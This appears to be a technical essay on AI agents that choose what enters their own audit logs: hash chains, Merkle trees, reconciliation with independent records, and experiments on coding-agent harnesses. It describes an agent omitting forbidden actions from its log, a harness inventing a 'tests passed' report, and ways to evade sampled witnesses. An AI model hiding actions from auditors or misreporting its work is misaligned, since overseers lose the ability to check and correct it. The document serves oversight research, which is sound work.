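# Selective emission: AI agents that choose what enters their own audit logs, and how to constrain them

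## Audit logs, hash chains and what selective emission means

An audit log is a record of events that lets someone who was not present check later what happened. Financial, medical and privacy regulations in many countries require businesses to keep such records, and organisations that run AI agents use them to find out what an agent did. Suppose an agent takes 41 actions during a night's work on a company's database, and its log has entries for all of them except the deletion of a table of backups. When an auditor examines the log in the morning, it passes every check. The entries run from 1 to 40 without a gap because each was numbered when it was written, the mathematical seals on them are intact, and an outside service confirms that the file already existed at six o'clock.

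Selective emission means recording some events and not others, by choice or by design, so that the log is incomplete even though no one has altered it. Cryptographers have worked since the early 1990s, with considerable success, on making it hard to alter a log unnoticed. But their methods apply only after someone or something has decided what to record.

### Who writes an agent's log

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. A large language model reads the task and produces a request to use a tool. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, parses the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and passes the list back to the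 model. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and the machines it works on.

The harness usually writes the log because every tool call passes through it. Write authority, the power to decide whether an event is logged and what the entry contains, can be split. The operator's engineers choose which kinds of event the harness records. The agent has some of this authority when it writes its own entries, can change the logging settings, or can act through a route the harness does not monitor. For example, if the agent writes a script and starts it with one shell command, the script may make fifty network requests while the harness records only that command.

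A log has integrity if no one has altered its entries since they were written. It is complete if every event that should have an entry has one. A recorder's coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass a point where the recorder can observe them. A harness that observes all 41 actions has full coverage, but its log can still lack one of them.

The difference matters more as agents work alone for longer. Pirch and colleagues describe a shift from assistants to delegated workers that act over many steps with little user contact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, describes agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, and argues that they fail mostly through a wrong sequence of actions rather than a wrong answer. Nobody watches a run that long as it happens. If a production database is gone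 the next day, the log is often the operator's only record of why, what the agent had read beforehand and whether a human approved the command. Yet such logs often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, according to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to measure how well an agent's record supports an audit.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, its hash, which serves as a fingerprint. Anyone can compute the hash quickly, but nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used this property to link a series of documents, so that the certificate for each one carried information from the certificate before. In a log the same idea takes this form:

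hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. The harness writes the first entry, joins it to h₀, hashes the result and stores the hash as h₁. It then joins h₁ to the second entry and hashes the result to get h₂, and so on up to h₄₀, which depends on the content and order of all 40 entries. An auditor repeats the calculation from h₀ and compares the results with the stored values.

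If someone later changes entry 17, the recomputed h₁₇ no longer matches the stored one. A forger who controls the whole file can hide the change by recomputing h₁₇ and every later hash through h₄₀. H is public, and the work takes a fraction of a second. So the chain protects the log only if someone outside the forger's reach already holds a copy of h₄₀, called a checkpoint. The auditor can then use the checkpoint to verify that the log contained exactly these 40 entries, in this order, when the outsider received it.

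Another line of work protects the log with secret keys, for machines that cannot send out checkpoints all the time. It aims to prevent an intruder who takes over a machine and finds its current key from altering earlier entries without detection. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described this property in a 1997 technical report, and Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with defining it first. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the same kind of key to access logs on machines that intruders may break into.

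*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect earlier log entries from forgery with little computation. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the latest hash in the chain, derives the next key with a one-way function, and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in after entry 30 finds the key for entry 31 but cannot recover the earlier keys from it, and so cannot forge codes for the first 30 entries.

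Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of that work, points out that once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants. Their method secures the entries made before a break-in. An agent with write authority controls what is written from the first entry, so there are no earlier, trustworthy entries to secure.

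### Merkle trees and external timestamps

Checking one entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint requires working through every entry between them. A Merkle tree requires fewer steps. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Showing that entry 17 belongs under the root takes only the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path up. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed that this cuts the work for N entries from about N steps to about log₂ N. For a log of 40 entries, that means at most six hashes.

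The saving grows with the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two structures on a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, a classic chain might need 800 megabytes, while the paper's tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The tree gives two kinds of proof, both about entries that are in it. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is at a particular position under a given root. An incremental proof shows that a newer root still contains, unchanged, everything an older root contained, so an auditor who has kept only the old root can confirm that nobody has rewritten the log as it grew.

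An external timestamp ties the log to a clock that the operator does not control. The operator sends the latest root or chain hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back without seeing the entries. A dishonest service could sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta's linking was meant to prevent that, because a forged certificate would have to fit between neighbouring certificates that other customers already hold. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in a newspaper, because libraries keep copies in many places.

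The timestamp proves that the record existed by the stated time, but not that it was written promptly. Haber and Stornetta state that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against back-dating. One solution they describe is to make the stamping part of the event. For example, a telephone switch could be built to process the next call only after receiving linking information from the previous one, which would prevent both back-dating and forward-dating of each call.

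### Telling selective emission from tampering

Several kinds of misconduct can leave a reader with a false picture, and the cryptography deals with them very unevenly.

| What someone does | Does the cryptography reveal it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, removes or reorders old entries | Yes | Someone else holds a checkpoint made after those entries |
| Cuts off the newest entries (truncation) | Yes | The reader knows where the log should end, from a later checkpoint or an authenticated closing entry |
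| Shows different logs to different readers | Yes | The readers compare checkpoints, or all take them from one public place |
| Writes an entry late | Partly | Frequent checkpoints show when the entry first appeared, but not when the event took place |
| Invents an event | No | Only evidence from outside the log can help |
| Never writes the entry (selective emission) | No | Only evidence from outside the log can help |

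Truncation is easily confused with selective emission because both leave events missing. If an intruder deletes the last ten entries of a 40-entry log, the first 30 still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik consider this attack realistic because an intruder most wants to remove the entries from just before the break-in. They found that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does not detect truncation in a log that is still open unless the trusted machine has the number of the latest entry. Writing entries at a fixed rate would supply that number, but events do not arrive at a fixed rate. Ma and Tsudik instead propose a single running signature over the whole log, which an attacker cannot reverse to match a shorter log. These defenses rely on the missing entries having once existed and changed a hash or signature, so they cannot detect the unlogged deletion in the opening example, which changed neither.

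A logger that shows different logs to different readers is harder to catch. Each version is valid by itself, so a reader who sees only one has no reason to suspect anything. Crosby and Wallach therefore require either that auditors exchange the checkpoints they have received or that the logger publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

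A late entry is selective emission for as long as the delay lasts, because anyone who reads the log in the meantime gets an incomplete one. Suppose an outsider takes checkpoints every hour. An entry dated 09:00 that first appears under the noon checkpoint is visibly late, but if the agent dates the same event 11:30, the checkpoints are consistent with the false date. Checkpoints don't detect invented events either. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious client could insert garbage, and promise only that no one can hide or change it afterwards.

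Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection adds. They generated artificial logs of 10,000 agent events and tampered with them at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at every position except the last, where no later entry exists to expose the change. Adding Merkle trees over batches of 100 events caught those changes too. Neither layer caught forked logs, which have two rival continuations, but also publishing the Merkle roots on a public blockchain exposed every fork. The full system added about 48 microseconds to a typical event, and they estimated that publishing would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network.

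Those perfect scores apply to events that the recorder had already received. The paper lists completeness as a non-goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, or something suppresses an event within a batch, nobody can tell from the log alone. The newest events in any such log are also exposed for a short time because they have no outside checkpoint yet. With batches of 100 and one event per second, this gap can cover up to 100 seconds of activity.

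Haber and Stornetta began with the laboratory notebook, which has numbered, sewn-in pages that a scientist fills in order, leaving none blank. A reader can see at once that a page has been torn out, but can't tell from the numbering whether the scientist left out an experiment.

### Missing events and missing details

An agent can log an event and still leave out the details an auditor needs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned, so the auditor knows that something happened but not what. They measure missing events and missing details separately, and both measures count only actions that matter to the rules in force, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals.

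- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one detail in the record ÷ all relevant actions.
- Record fidelity = the average, over the actions that do appear, of the share of necessary details that the record preserves. The necessary details are the smallest set from which one could reconstruct the action's effect outside the agent.

If all 41 actions in the opening example are relevant, its log has an action coverage rate of 40/41, or about 0.98. Suppose that each action needs five details (tool, arguments, output, caller and approval), and that another log lists all 41 actions but gives only the tool name for each. Its action coverage rate is 1, but its record fidelity is 0.2, and the deletion of the backups appears only as a "database call". Neither number can replace the other, because a log can include every action and still omit most of the details. The action coverage rate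 also differs from coverage as defined above, which concerns what a recorder was in a position to see rather than what ended up in the record.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule can be checked only with a certain field, and no relevant entry contains that field, then the record is not enough to determine whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. For example, a log without an approval field cannot be used to check whether the agent followed a rule requiring approval. Here, selective emission is built into the log's design, and it may result from an engineer's choice of format rather than any intent to hide something.

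In their other example, the problem is a missing entry rather than a thin one. An agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the log records both actions. It omits an earlier version of the email, which a policy check blocked before the agent altered the text and tried again. Without the blocked attempt, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary task from an attempt to get round the policy. The auditor cannot infer anything from the gap either, because a phase that never took place looks the same in the log as one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed, and treat the matter as an open problem.

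They also grade integrity on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures. The log with 40 entries would qualify for the top grade if the operator had signed every entry as it was written. Signing the entries later would not be enough, because a later signature cannot show that they were unaltered before the signing. Completeness cannot be graded in a similar way from the log alone. The denominator of the action coverage rate is the true number of relevant actions, and an auditor who has only the log can count 40 entries but cannot tell that there were 41 actions. Measuring the rate requires a list of the agent's actions from another source.

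## Why a sealed log cannot show what was never written: an agent that sends email

When an agent sends email, the firm's mail gateway can supply a second list of what the agent sent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a case about such an agent, extending the email example from Nian and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues invented the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

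The agent is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarize it and email documents to people outside the firm. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that statement, because it specifies no policy, period or records. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewrite it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

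Three systems keep records of these emails. The agent writes its own log, with signatures and a hash chain. The authorization server logs grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the March claim. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

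### Five states of the evidence

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

With all three logs, the auditor can establish that the email labelled tx-19 complied. The server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for a specific recipient and attachment. Four seconds later, the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient with a matching hash, and the agent's entry lists the same grant. The March claim remains unsupported until the auditor matches every other delivery in the same way.

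Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and has no grant that would cover the email, so it contradicts the claim. P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the confirmation shows only that the interface recorded a click under someone's account.

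Email tx-31 also lacks a grant in the agent's log, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so a person may have approved a grant that no longer appears anywhere. Zhao and colleagues treat this email as undecidable and say that reporting a violation would be an error.

In the last state, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor can't call it a violation by the agent without knowing who sent it. Another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, might show who did.

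No outside party holds a checkpoint of this log, so the operator could also have removed an entry and rebuilt the chain. A checkpoint could rule that out but would leave the other explanations open. Without the gateway, the auditor would have seen three entries with valid signatures and had no reason to look for a fourth email.

### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long treated these as separate questions. The international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, meaning that every transaction that should have been recorded was recorded. In guidance for its exam candidates, the accountancy body ACCA describes testing the occurrence of sales by picking ledger entries and tracing them back to invoices, dispatch notes and orders. To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction,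 starting from customer orders and checking that each one reached the ledger.

An auditor who traces the email agent's three log entries to the gateway finds all three deliveries, so the log passes the occurrence test. Tracing the gateway's four deliveries to the log exposes the missing entry. Reconciliation means tracing in both directions. An auditor who samples only from the agent's log can never select the unlogged email, however large the sample.

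### The argument, premise by premise

The case illustrates a general limit, which Zhao and colleagues prove. The argument has four premises:

1. The auditor reads only what the audited party wrote, along with seals computed from it.
2. The audited party could have taken a forbidden action without writing an entry.
3. If it had, nothing else that the auditor reads would be different.
4. The auditor's rule is sound, meaning that it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

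The rule can therefore never return "supported". In one possible history of March, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The auditor receives the same log either way, so it must give the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

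In symbols, let w be a possible history, R(w) the records the auditor reads in that history, and V the rule that turns records into a verdict. The two-worlds lemma is then:

If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)) = undecidable.

For any history w in which the claim is true, let w′ be the same history plus one forbidden email that the agent doesn't log. By the second and third premises, w′ is possible and R(w′) = R(w), so the lemma applies. In histories where the claim is false, "supported" would be a mistake.

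Let L(w) be the log of history w, and let its seals S(L) be the signatures, chain hashes and outside checkpoints made from it. If another history w′ produces the same log, the same seals verify for both histories. This also happens in practice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit 14 replies and invent 14 sentences, and the harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 records.

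One objection is that soundness is too strict a standard, because auditors ordinarily accept a low risk of error. Under a looser standard, a clean log is evidence only to the extent that the agent would have logged a violation. Suppose an auditor starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the agent sent an unapproved email. If the agent would have logged such an email half the time, a log without one lowers that chance to about 5%. If the agent would never have logged it, the chance stays at 10%, however strong the seals are.

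A better objection is to the second premise. Auditors of telephone companies can't observe past calls, so they usually test whether the company's systems capture calls correctly and pass them to billing. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* to ASA 315, the Australian counterpart of ISA 315, gives this as an example of revenue that auditors can't verify from transactions alone. An auditor of the email agent could likewise inspect the harness and test whether any email can be sent without a log entry. If none can, the second history above is impossible and the argument no longer applies. But the evidence for this comes from examining the recorder, and it holds only as long as the agent can't change the recorder or send email by another route.

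A legal duty to keep logs still allows an agent to write its own log unless the law also specifies who must write it. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify this.

### Timestamps, sequence numbers, heartbeats and checkpoints

Several common additions to a log detect useful things, but they all work by comparing the log with a trace that an entry left when it was written. They therefore can't detect that an email was sent if the agent never logged it.

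An outside timestamp limits back-dating, but the agent never wrote an entry for the fourth email, so there was nothing to stamp.

Sequence numbers reveal entries that went missing after being numbered. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that collect events from several machines over an unreliable network. It proves that if each machine numbers its events without gaps, and the monitor has event 14 but not event 13, then event 13 exists and is either lost or still on its way. This check never raises a false alarm. But if an agent sends four emails and logs only three, it numbers those entries 1, 2 and 3, which leaves no gap for the check to detect.

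A missing entry can show up if something other than the agent assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating multi-agent systems, puts outside witnesses at points such as tool calls and messages between agents, and each witness numbers what passes through it. If the mail gateway numbered every email and the agent had to copy the number into its log, leaving out the third email would produce a log that ran 1, 2, 4. An email sent by another route would still get no number, so omitting it would leave no gap. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated a gateway that numbered actions and then lost some of the records. When 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway, the 95% interval calculated from its numbering contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

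A heartbeat is an entry that a recorder writes at regular intervals even if nothing has happened. It helps distinguish a machine with nothing to report from one that an attacker has cut off, which numbering alone can't do. Kekatos and colleagues prove a result much like the two-worlds lemma for this setting. If an attacker can suppress messages, a monitor that must answer by a deadline can't always be both definite and right, so it needs the option of answering "unknown". Their remedy is for each machine to send a short message in every time window with the highest event number so far. If the message doesn't arrive, the monitor treats the machine as unavailable. If the number is higher than that of the last event received, the monitor can detect that the newest events are missing.

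When Kekatos and colleagues ran fault tests on a robot swarm, this protocol never gave a false all-clear, while a simpler coordinator gave three. But they assume that each machine reports its own events honestly, and they say catching one that under-reports requires an independent witness. The email agent could under-report by giving 3 as its highest number while still sending every heartbeat on time.

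Frequent checkpoints shorten the period in which someone can delete an entry unnoticed. In a test of *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents and keeping audit evidence, an outside checkpoint at entry 400 of a 600-entry log revealed the deletion when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550. In the extreme case, the logging machine sends every entry to a trusted machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey note that their cryptography is unnecessary if a fast, reliable channel for this is always open. Even then, the trusted machine would receive only the three entries that the email agent wrote.

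Checkpoints make some selective emission harder because they force an operator to choose what to omit early, when it may not yet know which entries will matter. If an outsider records a checkpoint of the log in March, an operator who hears of a complaint in April can't remove an entry the checkpoint covers without detection. But an agent that decides what to log as it acts, and knows the action is forbidden, already knows which entry to omit.

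### Why refuting a claim is easier than confirming it

Email tx-23 was enough to refute the firm's claim about the whole of March. The gateway recorded the delivery, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the claim is false in every history consistent with such records, so finding records of other emails later can't change that. Confirming the claim takes evidence about all the emails, including any that nobody has mentioned, so a thousand approved emails in the agent's log are not enough.

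Refutation also requires a complete log when the violation is an absence. The missing grant for tx-23 is evidence against the firm only because the server's log is complete for the period. The log for tx-31 is lost, so the absence of a grant there proves nothing. The auditor also has to show that the agent took the action. The gateway proves that somebody sent the fourth email, but the account is shared, so the sender may not have been the agent.

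So a second record may show that an email is missing from the log without proving that the agent broke a rule. This still helps the auditor a lot, because they now know which email to ask about.

### What the argument assumes

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. It does not control the independent writers, which accurately record whatever passes through them, and it can't alter or forge their records. An approval that an independent writer logs under a signed-in account counts as the account holder's.

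The impossibility result holds even without the ban on invented actions. An agent that can also invent entries has more ways to produce the same log, which makes the claim harder to confirm. The ban matters more for refutation and reconciliation. Without it, an entry in the agent's log doesn't prove that the agent acted. The agent could also add a fictitious approved email so that its log and the gateway's both list four. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss this, so the auditor has to match individual emails by recipient and attachment hash.

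Errors by the independent writers do more damage. If the gateway fails to record a delivery, the auditor may confirm a false claim, and if it records a delivery that never happened, the auditor may blame an agent that did nothing wrong. A set of authentic records may also be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for agents' actions, notes that someone who requests all the receipts for an action can verify each one returned but can't tell whether others are missing. An agent that gained control of a person's signed-in session could also obtain grants that look properly approved.

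A log's independence also depends on whose conduct is in question. In the email case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the grant log, so these logs can serve as a check on the team that runs the agent. But if a regulator wants to know whether the firm as a whole is telling the truth, all three records come from the audited party, and the impossibility argument applies to them together. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they ask outsiders to confirm a balance. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* to the standard ASA 330 warns that answers may be less reliable if they come from a party related to the firm.

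Even a gateway that logs accurately records only the email that passes through it. If the agent can post the same document to a website, the gateway log may include every email and still omit the disclosure. Zhao and colleagues therefore present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for confirming a claim. They say that sufficient conditions would have to include more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

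### When a second writer sees only some actions

Recording every action twice may be too expensive or intrusive, so a second writer might record a random sample. Suppose it sees each action with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent omits k actions from its own log. An auditor who compares the two records finds an omission if the second writer saw at least one of the k actions. The chance that all of them escape is:

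P(all k escape) = (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Omitted actions (k) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | about 1 in a million |

Sampling therefore works well against an agent that habitually omits actions, but it will often miss a single important omission. If the agent deletes one set of backups and leaves the deletion out of its log, a 20% sample misses it four times in five. A sample that turns up nothing limits how many omissions are likely, but a sound rule still wouldn't label the claim "supported", because an unseen violation remains possible.

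The second writer must also sample individual actions at random. If it instead records 20% of the agent's sessions in full, and all ten omissions happen in one session, it has an 80% chance of missing them all, the same as for a single omission.

Comparing two incomplete records can also give an estimate of how many actions are missing from both, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose the agent's log lists 80 actions, a second log lists 50, and 40 appear in both. The agent's log contains 40 of the 50 actions in the second log, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all actions, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two logs together list 90 different actions, so about ten are in neither.

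Theodoro tested a version of this on a live system by shutting down and restarting the components that carried its logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too low to show that the method met its 90% target. The estimate depended heavily on a record of the system's final state, made separately from the activity logs. Without that record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

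These methods fail if the agent can tell which actions the second writer sees, because it can log those honestly and omit only others. No omitted action is then in the second record, so the probability of escape is 1 for any k, even though the second writer still sees 20% of what the agent does. Imperfect knowledge is nearly as damaging. Suppose the agent recognizes nine in ten of the witnessed actions and never mistakes an unwitnessed action for a witnessed one. If it omits only actions it believes are unwitnessed, each has about a 2.4% chance of being in the second record, and ten omissions all escape 78% of the time instead of 11%.

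An agent may easily learn which actions the second writer records. If the second writer is a mail gateway, it records all email and no shell commands, and an agent can work that out from which tools pass through it. "20% of actions" then describes a fixed set of routes, and the formula doesn't apply. Estimates from overlapping logs fail in a similar way. In Theodoro's simulations, raising the loss rate by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final-state record cut the share of intervals containing the true number from about 95% to 19%. The intervals barely widened, so an auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

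Crosby and Wallach identify the same weakness in checks for tampering. A logger that knows nobody will audit a particular commitment can freely change the events it covers, so they require every commitment to have some chance of an audit. To catch omissions, the second writer has to choose its sample unpredictably and keep the choice secret until the agent's log is fixed. If the auditor takes an outside checkpoint of the log before revealing which actions the second writer saw, the agent can't add the missing entries without leaving evidence that it wrote them late.

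## Sixteen agent frameworks and a second record: the Hearsay experiments

The email agent's auditor could check the agent's log against a mail gateway, but a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, usually leaves only the log that its harness wrote. Dai and colleagues call such a log hearsay because it amounts to one party's account of its own conduct. They looked at how many harnesses keep a better record, measured how much a careful reader can learn from a hearsay log, and then built a second record to compare it with.

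### The audit of sixteen frameworks

The sixteen frameworks include OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Thirteen come from an earlier survey of coding agents' source code and three from a separate reading. Claude Code is missing because the audit needed public source code at a fixed version.

None of the sixteen frameworks in the audit keeps an append-only record that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write. Thirteen keep no append-only log. Cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness do, but only the harness writes to it. deepseek-harness also computes a checksum over its own log. Using a finer scale, Dai and colleagues found that fourteen of the sixteen either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite or delete it in normal operation, so most don't provide integrity, let alone completeness.

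Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, reached the verdicts by reading the source code, one property of one framework at a time. It received the property's definition but not the hypothesis, and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A script rejected verdicts that cited nonexistent files. Three readings decided each verdict by majority, and another model then checked every "absent" verdict for code the first had missed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a different company, repeated the whole process and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. It gave partial credit to the sixteenth, aider, but people who reviewed the disagreement upheld the stricter verdict.

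The human check on the audit was weaker. Two people re-judged 33 of the model's verdicts, none of them about independent records, and agreed with 26. This was one verdict short of the 80% agreement that Dai and colleagues had required in advance, so they dropped their claims about the properties those verdicts covered. The finding that no framework has an independent record therefore rests mostly on models' reading of code, although a single file containing an outside writer would refute it. The finding also covers only what the frameworks contain, and an operator may still run a framework behind its own logging gateway.

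### A forced omission and an accidental one

Dai and colleagues used aider for the test in which a harness wrote false records under a valid hash chain. They intercepted the function that adds the model's replies to aider's chat history. In 14 runs, aider omitted the model's first reply from the file. In another 14, it added a closing passage that the model had not produced, claiming that the tests had been run again and had all passed. The chain verified in every run because aider computed it over whatever it had written.

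SWE-agent's saved records omitted some tool calls even without interference. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent runs none of them and tells the model to send just one. The saved record leaves out both the rejected reply and the rejection. The same happens when a call has an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the records, affecting 19 runs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls together with others, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the other two remain unexplained.

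Nearly all of these are calls that SWE-agent refused to run, so the records are missing attempts rather than actions. An auditor may still need to know about them, as with the blocked email in the earlier example. The saved records contain nothing false, and each record appears complete.

The amount SWE-agent leaves out depends heavily on the model it runs. Of its 28 records per model, 4 were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5, which more often sent calls that the harness refused. An engineer who checked the logging with one model and then switched to another would have had no warning of the difference. Dai and colleagues found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

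### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful enough reader could spot such problems from the record alone. They had five harnesses work on fourteen software bugs for at most seven minutes per run. Eight of the bugs were modelled on failures in real products, and six came from a public benchmark. Three language models then read the records, along with the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code. They named the bug in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. From the final code alone, none named it in more than 17%, so the records were useful.

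Noticing a false record was much harder. The researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed a message, altered one, or added a made-up one. To make the changes hard to see, they revised their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the changed copy only 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro still did slightly better than chance, at 61%. Each reader then judged one version at a time. Twenty people did the same, with three judging each copy.

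| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered records flagged | Copies with a removed message flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini had a high detection rate, but it also flagged two in five honest records. DeepSeek flagged records with a removed message about as often as records with nothing wrong, so its verdicts were almost no help in detecting omissions.

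The aider records gave a cleaner test, because there the harness had written falsely from the start. When asked whether each record was a faithful account, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, respectively. Claude rejected all 14 records that contained the invented passage. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, the same number as among the honest records, so it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. According to the passage, tests had been run, but the record contained no test output, so a suspicious reader could find the contradiction. But when Claude was asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented passage as the agent's own report every time.

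A stronger reader would probably catch more contradictions, but an omission need not create any. When it doesn't, the two-worlds lemma applies to every reader, however skilled.

The models also overestimated how good their evidence was. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The models marked 87%, 96% and 94%. A mechanical rule that traced each quotation to its author marked only 69%, 41% and 48%, even though it accepted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written. Five people checked 100 of the quotations and agreed with the rule on 82.

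Giving the readers a second record hardly changed how often they named the bug. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude's rate fell by six points. Dai and colleagues used a program to compare the two records for alterations, rather than asking the readers to do it.

### How the second writer works

A harness can write anything in its own log, but to get anything done it must call the model and act on its environment, meaning the files and programs on the machine. The second writer logs these calls and actions from outside the harness, in a record called the ledger.

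1. Every request from the harness to the model goes through a logging proxy, a program that passes messages on and keeps a copy. The proxy stores the request and the model's reply.
2. On the environment side, a tracing tool records each process that starts and each file that changes. In later experiments it also recorded each process's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure.
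3. Both recorders write to an append-only database table, protected by hash chains and external timestamps.
4. Another small program copies the harness's own record as it grows, so that any later edit shows.
5. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units and compares them with the ledger. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.

The comparison reconciles the ledger and the harness's record in both directions. One check looks for each unit of the ledger in the harness's record. Any unit missing there is an omission, which is how the check found SWE-agent's missing calls. The reverse check looks for each unit of the harness's record in the ledger. A unit with no match is either invented, like aider's closing passage, or altered. If a harness changes "failed" to "passed" in a test result, the changed text matches nothing that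 went to the model.

Each harness saves its record in its own format, so each needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the record into units. The reverse check also needs a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as an error message. The rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code.

All this depends on the harness having no other route to the model and no way to write to the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues enforced both conditions by closing every network route except the proxy and giving the harness side and the environment side separate database accounts. No connection outside the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

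### How well reconciliation worked

The tests became gradually more like a real audit, in which the auditor has one unfamiliar record and no original to compare it with.

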